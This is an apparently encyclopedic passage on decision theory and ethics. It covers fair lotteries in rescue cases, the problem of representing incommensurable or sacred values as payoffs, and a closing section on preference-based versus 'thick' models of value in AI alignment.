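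Fairness in this sense concerns only how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that equal treatment can be perfectly fair even if nobody gets any of the good. Destroying the kidney would therefore treat both patients fairly, although it would be worse than saving one of them.

Broome's account also fits conflicts between people better than conflicts between values. A coin toss could give both officials, or the citizens who agree with them, a fair chance of getting their rule. It is less clear that privacy itself can have a claim. Someone torn between privacy and openness in a personal decision could toss a coin, but this would not treat anyone more fairly.

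### One person against five

The best-known dispute about lotteries concerns a case in Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). A rescuer has a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Most people think the rescuer should save the five. Taurek said he would toss a coin, which would give each person an equal chance of survival.

Taurek pointed out that if David were a friend, many people would find it acceptable to give him the drug. He could not see how to reconcile this with the belief that the five deaths would be so much worse that the rescuer has a duty to prevent them. One reply is that common-sense morality lets people favour their friends but still requires them to count the numbers when everyone is a stranger. John Sanders tests Taurek's view by replacing the five with ten billion people, who would still get only an even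 chance from Taurek's coin toss.

It is unclear whether Taurek thought a rescuer must toss the coin or may pick either group. *Never just save the few* uses moral uncertainty to argue against the second view. If numbers don't matter, saving the five is permissible, and if they do, saving only David may be wrong, so saving the five is the safer choice. This argument does not work against someone who thinks the coin toss is required, because then saving the five without a toss could also be wrong.

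A weighted lottery is a compromise between tossing a coin and always saving the five. In Jens Timmermann's version, which *A New Taurek Problem* discusses, each of the six people has a 1/6 chance of winning. If one of the five wins, the rescuer can save the other four too, so the group has a 5/6 chance of being saved.

| Procedure | David's chance | Each of the five's chance | Expected number of lives saved |
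|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

Saunders, in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends weighted lotteries by appealing to fairness and Pareto efficiency. Timmermann's procedure combines the two. When a rescuer can save either David or five other people, drawing one name gives all six the same chance, and also saving the winner's companions makes nobody worse off. Iwao Hirose replies in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007) that what matters is how the rescuer distributes the good of being saved, not the chance of it. He also argues that the rescuer can take David into account without giving him a chance.

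Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues instead that a coin toss is the only fair procedure in this case, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. This explains why David's claim matters without giving him an even chance. But Broome's theory of fairness alone does not determine how much good is enough to outweigh fairness. *Absolute fairness and weighted lotteries* proposes treating fairness as a matter of degree, which would make such trade-offs easier to describe.

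If the rescuer must choose between two individuals, an even lottery saves one life, just as choosing directly would. A lottery is harder to justify when one outcome is much better than the other. The officials' original game resembles the first case because A and B have mirror-image payoffs, but only if those payoffs are comparable and the citizens affected by each rule have equally strong claims.

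### Objections to lotteries

A lottery can select an option that is wrong by most of the relevant values. If one of five advisers wants to publish everybody's medical records and the other four think this would be seriously wrong, a lottery that gives each adviser an equal chance of deciding would lead to publication one time in five. The advisers could first exclude intolerable options, as Gaus excludes any rule that someone ranks below having no rule. But they would have to agree on what counts as intolerable, and if every adviser has a veto, there may be no options left.

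Bradley notes in *Saving People and Flipping Coins* that saving the greater number is a principle about what the rescuer should finally do, while giving equal chances is at least partly about how he should decide. If the coin favours David, the fairness of the toss does not make his survival a better outcome than the survival of the five. So a defender of the coin toss has to say that a fair procedure can sometimes justify acting on a worse result.

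Another complaint is that a coin toss gives the loser no reason why the winning option is better. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, describe a New York judge who tossed a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. He was censured because his method offended society's "commitment to rationality", not because his critics thought he had chosen the wrong sentence.

Keren and Teigen asked students about a hospital with one intensive-care place and two patients, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who had caused the accident that injured them both. Of 61 students who judged the arguments for each patient, 59% thought the arguments were equally strong. Of a separate 58 who had to choose, only 17% chose a coin toss. In a second experiment that emphasised fairness, 76% judged the two sides equal and 36% chose the coin. Emphasising fairness seems to have made the coin more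 acceptable, but most participants still preferred to choose a patient. These cases were hypothetical, and people may object less to lotteries when little is at stake.

Elster thinks this reluctance reflects a preference for "the rituals of reason" over accepting reason's limits. A hospital can explain that it used a lottery because the patients had equally strong claims and a random draw protected them from favouritism. This gives the losing patient a reason to accept the procedure, though not a reason to think the other patient deserved the place more.

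Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, adds that tossing a coin can make people regret a bad choice less, because they feel less responsible for it. This may help someone choosing between restaurants, but it is a poor reason for an official to toss a coin over other people's privacy, since reducing the official's regret does not help the citizens who lose.

A single draw also cannot balance the gains and losses, and if it settles the matter permanently, the loser may have to live with the result for good. Repeated draws may not balance them either. If the officials toss a coin each year for ten years, there is an 11% chance that one of them will get their rule in two years or fewer, while taking turns would guarantee five years each. When the officials can take turns or divide what is at stake without losing much, doing so is usually fairer than a lottery. When they can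 do neither, someone loses whether the choice is made directly or by lottery, but a lottery gives each of them a chance of winning.

The options may also differ in how easy they are to reverse. The officials can release private records later, but they can't make published records private again. An even coin toss doesn't account for this difference unless the parties considered it when setting the odds. The parties might reasonably keep the records closed for now, even if they think the arguments for each rule are equally good.

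### Agreed lotteries

An agreed coin toss and a mixed equilibrium can give two options equal chances, but the mixed equilibrium often leaves the officials without a rule, while the coin toss always gives them one. The officials can also set the coin's odds to reflect their claims, whereas in the mixed equilibrium each official's odds depend on the other's payoffs. If they agree to the coin toss freely and in advance, the loser has also accepted the risk of losing.

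The officials' coin is also stable, since it is a correlated equilibrium, but stability alone would not make it fair. A coin that picked A 99% of the time would be just as stable, because neither official would gain by unilaterally departing from its result.

The agreement must also be free of the unfair pressure that can distort other bargains. If the openness official wins a 75% chance of B only because he cares less about the records system failing, the lottery does not remove the objection to his bargaining power. The parties must also be unable to control the lottery's outcome. Elster recounts how Darius and his rivals agreed to give the empire to the man whose horse neighed first at an appointed place. Darius rigged the contest by putting his horse with a mare there beforehand. Elster suggests basing the draw on a past event whose result nobody knows, and letting one party choose the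 event while another decides which result stands for which option.

An agreement made in advance can also favour having no lottery. Suppose David and the other five had to choose a policy before learning who would need the whole dose, with each of them equally likely to be that person. Always saving the five would give each an 83% chance of survival, compared with 72% under the weighted lottery and 50% under the coin toss. All six would have reason to agree to save the five. David could object that he never made such an agreement and already knows he is the one who would die under it. Whether the hypothetical agreement binds him depends on whether impartiality or actual bargaining should settle the matter, the question that divided Rawls and Braithwaite.

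## Whether values can be written as payoffs

To agree on fair odds for a lottery between rules A and B, the officials must each be able to say how much the two rules matter. Voting needs only a ranking from each person, but mixed equilibria, Nash's bargaining solution and expected choiceworthiness all need payoffs that measure strength of preference. Such payoffs exist only if a person can rank every pair of options, can compare unlike goods on one scale, and would accept a small enough risk of something terrible for the sake of something better. Critics deny each of these assumptions, and some think preferences are the wrong thing to measure even when they meet all three.

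### Options that resist ranking

In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this reasoning the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

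Payoffs cannot represent such a case. If law gets 10 and neither career is better, music must get 10 too. The improved legal career then gets slightly more than 10, which puts it above music.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways two things can compare. She thinks options like these careers can stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo, for instance, seem to be on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to somebody clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. *Parity and Comparability* objects that this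 principle may assume what it is supposed to prove, since someone who believes in incomparability will expect it to begin somewhere along the series.

Parity matters when someone chooses because, in Chang's view, a choice is rational only if some comparison between the options supports it. But payoffs cannot represent parity, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Other philosophers deny that the ranking has a gap. Some say that one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but the chooser doesn't know which. John Broome and others think "better than" is vague, like "bald", so it may be indeterminate whether one career is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Either view could be right, but neither gives an arbitrator a single number to use as the payoff. Suppose the privacy official cannot rank getting rule B for certain against a gamble between rule A and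 no rule when the chance of A is between 40% and 60%. Her payoff from B could then be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, on a scale where A is worth 2. Nash's solution would give A a 67% chance if her payoff from B is 0.8 and a 25% chance if it is 1.2.

Gaps in a ranking can also cost a person money. Suppose she chooses a musical career over a legal one, then switches to a slightly worse legal career, then to a musical career slightly worse than her first, and finally pays to get her original musical career back. Each switch seemed permissible, but she is back where she started with less money. Broome answers that people may change their minds as long as they disown their earlier choice, but that endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. Chang thinks a person can commit to one of two options that are on a par, which gives her a new reason to stick with it.

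### Duties that nothing outweighs

An official might believe that no amount of convenience could justify leaking a patient's records. James Griffin called this relation between values "trumping", and on its own it can be represented with payoffs. Suppose the first convenience is worth 1 and each later one is worth half the one before. Their total never exceeds 2, so keeping the records private always outweighs them if it is worth 3.

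Preferences about risk can be impossible to write as payoffs. Suppose the official would like a more efficient records system, but refuses to replace the present one if there is any chance of a leak. Let a leak be worth 0 and the efficient system, without a leak, be worth 1. The present system must be worth more than a 99% chance of the efficient one, more than a 99.9% chance, and so on, so it must be worth at least 1. But she prefers the efficient system when there is no risk of a leak, so the present one must also be worth less than 1. No payoff can meet both conditions, because her preferences violate continuity.

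Few people act as if nothing could outweigh a life. Even someone who says so will drive to a shop for milk, although driving carries a small risk of killing somebody. Most defenders of strict duties would say that the duty forbids knowingly harming people, not every act that might harm them. This is plausible, but the duty then depends on what a person does and knows, which a list of outcomes may leave out.

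One can also give up continuity and use two numbers for each outcome, one for the duty and one for everything else, where the second number counts only when the first is tied. Some games then have no equilibrium. For example, the fugitive with three equally safe bridges might care about the view only when his chances of escape are exactly equal. In the only equilibrium of the game where he cares about escape alone, every bridge gives him the same chance, so with the view as a tiebreaker he will always take the bridge with the best view. The pursuer will then wait there, and the fugitive will want to switch. No pair of strategies is stable, even if both men randomise.

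### Different ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson objects to the single scale itself. On her account, something is good if it is rational to value it, and there are different ways to value things. In one of her examples, the only way to save one's dying mother is to give up a friendship. Anderson thinks people ordinarily approach such a choice by considering what they owe to a mother and what they owe to a friend, rather than whether the mother or the friendship is worth more. She adds that a comparison of overall worth is neither true nor false if it has no practical use, as with a ranking of all works of art by their beauty.

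Chang answers that people sometimes do need these comparisons, as a museum does if it can afford only one of two paintings. She also denies that two goods must share some property to be comparable. This is a good defense of payoffs, which record rankings rather than amounts of a property that privacy and openness share. Anderson could accept that the person with the dying mother ends up with a ranking, but still say that the ranking comes from a decision about obligations and does not help anyone make that decision.

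Raz argued that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, this is because a "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". He did not think it was because companionship is worth more than money, since people who choose money would then be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's view seems to make incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

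Raz's example also raises a practical problem for the lottery method of measuring payoffs. Somebody would have to ask the husband or wife what chance of what sum would make the month apart acceptable. That question is itself insulting, so asking it could change the preferences it is meant to measure.

### Commitment and integrity

Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams raised a different problem, which remains even if a person can rank everything. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, since your own welfare is affected. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. A payoff can easily include sympathy, but commitment can lead people to choose something they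 know is worse for them, and then a number that predicts their choices does not measure their welfare.

Bargaining theory often uses one number both to predict what people will accept and to measure what they gain. Suppose the privacy official defends rule A out of duty, even though it hurts her career somewhat, while her colleague prefers rule B because it makes his work more pleasant. Nash's solution can still predict what they would accept. But calling the result a fair division of gains is misleading, because her "gain" is fulfilling a duty, while his is an easier job.

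Williams gives the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare. He has a family to support, and an older colleague can get him a job in a weapons laboratory. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the research with more zeal. Utilitarians would probably tell him to take it. Williams thought this treated George's opposition as one preference to add to everyone else's, when it is a conviction around which he has built his life. He saw expecting George to drop it whenever other preferences outweigh it as an attack on his integrity.

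This objection is weaker against a bargaining solution than against a utilitarian sum, because George can refuse any agreement he thinks is worse than no agreement. But a bargaining solution still treats his conviction as something he might trade for enough of something else. That is harmless in some cases, such as Paul's. He gave up meat in exchange for Victoria's donations to the poor, sacrificing a convenience to promote what he cares about most. George would have to give up the thing he cares about most, so an arbitrator who asked what he would accept in return would be misunderstanding him.

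### Payoffs as records of choice

Binmore thinks objections like these expect too much of payoffs. In his account, an option has a higher payoff because the player would choose it, not the other way round. If George would refuse the job, refusing gets the higher payoff whether his reason is principle, fear or habit, so the payoff doesn't show which option is more valuable.

One rejoinder is that the conflict of values must then be resolved before anyone can write the game down. This is true of a conflict within one person. If the privacy official is torn between privacy and openness, nobody can fill in her payoffs until she knows what she would choose, and by then she no longer needs the game to decide. The rejoinder is much weaker against conflicts between people, because both officials may know exactly what they would choose and still disagree about which rule to adopt.

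Binmore's defence also makes it harder to use game theory to arbitrate. If payoffs only record choices, an equal division of gains in payoffs need not be equal in anything that matters morally. An arbitrator who calls the division fair needs a further premise, for example that people are entitled to have their choices respected.

Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) argue in *Angels and devils on our shoulders* that fixed preferences don't let players decide whether to be moral. In their model, players therefore choose a moral principle as well as an action. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can adopt empathy or selfishness. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, players cooperate more when the stakes are high and less when the temptation to defect is high, which largely matches experimental results. However, the model needs a payoff for every combination of principles and actions, so the modeler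 has already put empathy and selfishness on one scale.

### Building duties into outcomes

Philosophers call treating a duty as part of the outcome "consequentialising". Suppose an official has promised a patient to keep his file closed. "The file is open" and "the file is open because I broke my promise" can count as different outcomes, and the official can rank the second much lower. Hammerton used this approach when he ranked mutual cooperation first for each person. Istrate notes that designers can also write moral concerns into an artificial agent's utilities, but that keeping those concerns explicit may be important for building such agents.

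If the penalty for breaking the promise is 100 points, the official will break it for a medical benefit worth 101, and she will accept a 1% risk of breaking it for a benefit worth slightly more than 1. Some people accept that benefits can outweigh promises in this way. But an absolute duty would need an infinite penalty. Any option with some chance of a breach would then be infinitely bad, so the official could not prefer a 1% risk to a 99% risk.

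Redescribing outcomes can also make the theory empty, which is the danger Diamond's defenders faced over the coin toss. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. No payoffs can represent these choices. But if "A when the alternative was B" is a different outcome from "A when the alternative was C", and likewise for B and C, the cycle disappears. Any pattern of choices then fits some set of payoffs, unless there is an independent rule about which differences make two outcomes distinct.

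Another limit is that some outcomes cannot be lottery prizes. Payoffs get their meaning from lotteries, and the method requires that any outcome can be a prize in any lottery. But no lottery can award "the file is open because I freely broke my promise", because if a draw opens the file, the official has not freely broken the promise.

Timing also makes some values hard to write as payoffs. Many people think it wrong to break one promise now even to prevent themselves from breaking two next year. A payoff that subtracts points for each promise the official breaks would favour breaking the one now. She could instead subtract points only for promises broken today, but then her ranking of the same events would change from day to day. A finite penalty may be good enough for predicting what she does, but it is a poor account of why she keeps her word, since she probably does so because she owes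 it to the patient and not to keep her own record clean.

### Games with several payoffs, or none

Some theorists have adapted game theory to players who will not put everything they care about on one scale. In 1959 Lloyd Shapley studied games with vector payoffs, in which each outcome gives a player a list of numbers, one for each thing the player cares about. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can change only their own strategy and raise one number on their list without lowering another.

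Suppose each official cares whether the records system works and whether their own department follows their favourite rule, but won't weigh one against the other. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Each cell gives the privacy official's list first.

| | Openness official: A | Openness official: B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy official: A | (1, 1); (1, 0) | (0, 1); (0, 1) |
| Privacy official: B | (0, 0); (0, 0) | (1, 0); (1, 1) |

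Agreement on A and agreement on B are both equilibria, as before, but so is the clash in which each official keeps their favourite rule. If the privacy official switched to B, the system would work but her department would lose rule A. By her standards, that outcome is neither better nor worse than the clash.

In 2005 Sophie Bade extended this approach to players with incomplete preferences. She showed that an outcome is an equilibrium of such a game exactly when it is an equilibrium under some way of filling the gaps in the players' rankings. If both officials gave a working system more than half the weight, they would want to match each other, but if both gave it less than half, they would insist on their own rules and clash. Since neither official has set a weight, all these outcomes count as equilibria, so equilibrium rules out less than it would if the rankings had no gaps.

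Incomplete preferences can still be enough to decide between some gambles. Caspar Hare describes a choice between two acts whose results are on a par. Suppose the first act gives a person the legal career plus a small bonus if a coin lands heads, and the musical career plus the bonus if it lands tails. The second gives her music on heads and law on tails, with no bonus. However the coin lands, the first act's result is not better than the second's, because the bonus is too small to make either career better than the other. But the first act offers the same even chance of each career plus a bonus, and Hare thinks she should choose it. If several payoff functions represent her preferences, one for each way of filling the gaps, each gives the first act a higher average payoff, which fits Hare's view.

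Valerio Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc instead recommend letting preferences depend on how people describe an action. Someone might be willing to "take" money from another player but not to "steal" it, even if the amounts are the same. This helps explain behaviour that outcomes alone do not, but a game may have no equilibrium once descriptions can include what other people expect. Suppose a woman wants to give her friend a present only if he isn't sure he will get one. In equilibrium, he predicts her strategy correctly. If she plans to give the present for certain, he is sure he will get it, so she prefers not to give it. If she plans not to give it, or to decide at random, he isn't sure he will get it, so she prefers to give it. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

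*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) defines equilibrium without payoffs. A player only has to rank her own actions for each combination of actions the other players might take. If the other player randomises, her ranking for each of his possible actions counts as a ballot, weighted by the probability of that action, and a voting rule picks her best response. Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists for several families of voting rules, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries. Vincent Conitzer had conjectured that defining mixed equilibria requires numerical payoffs.

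In the officials' original game, the privacy official ranks A first if her colleague plays A, and B first if he plays B, so A wins the vote if he plays it more than half the time. In the mixed equilibrium, both officials play each rule half the time, instead of playing their favourite with probability 2/3. But the privacy official's ballots would be the same if she preferred B, because the method doesn't require her to compare agreement on A with agreement on B. It avoids this difficult comparison between values by leaving out the officials' disagreement over which rule is better.

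The choice of voting rule can also change the best response. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. The best response under the Borda count is to play rock every time, whereas under the maximal lottery it is to play rock 50% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 10%, because the ballots form a Condorcet cycle. If the players do have hidden payoffs, ignoring them can also weaken performance guarantees. For one simple learning method in two-player games, the worst-case bound on what a player could still gain by deviating rises from 1/2 to 3/4 of the payoff scale, even under favourable assumptions.

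Gemp and colleagues applied the theory to 115 elections in which groups of four people chose a leader for a task. Each person ranked the other candidates and stated how willing they were to lead. In about 70% of the elections, at least one person could have got a result they preferred by acting differently. So the method can analyse real rankings, but it did not predict most of these elections.

### Sacred values

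If Raz is right about the indignant spouse, offering people more for something they refuse to trade could make them less willing to give it up. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The researchers classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they rejected any compromise on an issue, however much it would benefit their people. 46% of the settlers were absolutists about the Land of Israel, 54% of the students about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

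The researchers randomly assigned participants in each experiment to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The table summarises two of the six deals.

| Version | Settlers | Refugees |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel |
| Added material benefit | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years |
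| Added symbolic concession | Palestinians give up their claims to a right of return | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

People who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it included a material benefit, as one would expect from bargaining theory, whereas absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. In one experiment with settlers, this happened even though the added benefit was a prosperous life free from war and terrorism.

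Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among absolutist students, they cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. If 20% had reacted this way to the basic deal, about 11% would have done so with the concession. The odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters among settlers, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so greater confidence probably doesn't explain the change.

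These results are evidence against the common assumption that each part of a deal has its own value and that a negotiator can add these values up. For people who regard the land as sacred, a payment can have negative value because of what it is payment for. The results do not rule out representing sacred values as payoffs, because an absolutist can rank the deal with money below the same deal without it. They also do not show that sacred values are infinitely important, since an opponent's concession made the compromise less objectionable.

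The evidence is limited because all the deals were hypothetical and the main tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for effects only in the predicted direction. On one measure of settlers' support for violence, the benefit of symbolic concessions was only borderline. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to be absolutists, so the difference between the two groups may have other causes.

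In a text published by the Library of Social Science (2018), Scott Atran reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. This extends the finding to more places, but it is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same research programme. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, still describes sacred values as highly resistant to negotiation. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that support for violence had more to do with meaning and justice than with practical benefits. That result is broadly consistent with Atran's work, but the study did not test whether payments backfire.

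Some earlier, more sceptical researchers concluded from laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students, that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred" and that people give them up when offered enough in return. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, give a different reason to think compromise is possible. In spring 2022 they asked representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank peace deals and the status quo. Each deal either changed or kept the existing arrangement on each of eight issues, which makes 256 possible deals. They estimate that, on average, both populations preferred 55 of these to the status quo.

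They then looked for the deals with the largest Nash product. One of the best deals combined Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, freedom of movement, open access to holy sites and a release of prisoners. All 55 deals included this recognition, which closely resembles what students were asked to concede in the earlier experiments.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cavatorta and colleagues assumed that people make trade-offs and that each issue adds a fixed amount to a deal's value, so their model could not detect a payment that backfires. They also estimated averages, which can hide people who reject every deal. A quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above all eight deals they saw. Among Israelis who reported that they or someone they knew had been a victim of the conflict's violence, the number of mutually acceptable deals was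 23, compared with 99 among other Israelis. (The paper's conclusion gives 29 instead of 23.) The payoffs came from a statistical model of rankings, not from choices between lotteries, so they do not quite have the meaning Nash's solution requires. All the answers predate the war that began in October 2023.

### Preferences and reasons in AI alignment

A similar dispute exists in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that rationality does not require an agent to maximise expected utility. They proposed that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards.

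*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the criticism, arguing that preference data mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. If someone scrolls through social media for three hours, the data look the same whether she is enjoying contact with friends or cannot stop. Preferences also leave out reasons. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because it thinks free speech helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the other way to protect people's dignity. A preference model records only the opposite rankings, as if the groups had different tastes, and leaves out the arguments that might change their minds.

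In their view, writing values down in ordinary language does not solve the problem. An AI system told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't settle which of these is helpful.

Edelman and colleagues instead want "thick models of value", which set conditions on what counts as a value. For example, a model might include only considerations that are part of living well, and not those that are merely a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response. People who begin with opposing slogans may turn out to care about similar things, such as being kind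 and supportive.

Defenders of preferences can reply that economists already know how to exclude addiction and manipulation, for example by counting only the preferences people would have with full information. Edelman and colleagues answer that nobody can define full information or a distorted choice without relying on a view about what is good for people. This seems right, but the same objection applies to thick models. Somebody has to decide that wealth is only a means and that "family values" is a slogan. A person who sincerely cares about either could object that this decision overrules her choice, which a crude preference model would have counted.

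Thick models also do not remove the need to combine values. Edelman and colleagues suggest looking for a broader value that explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, respect for a listener might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. Such a value may not always exist, or people may disagree about what it recommends. Negotiated standards face a similar difficulty. Whether people accept a standard will depend partly on what they expect to happen if talks fail, which brings back the problem of bargaining power.

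The proposal is strongest as an account of what developers should ask people. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Even with a detailed record of everyone's reasons, a developer must decide which answer the girl receives when those reasons conflict. If such decisions meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, payoffs can represent them, but not the reasons behind them.
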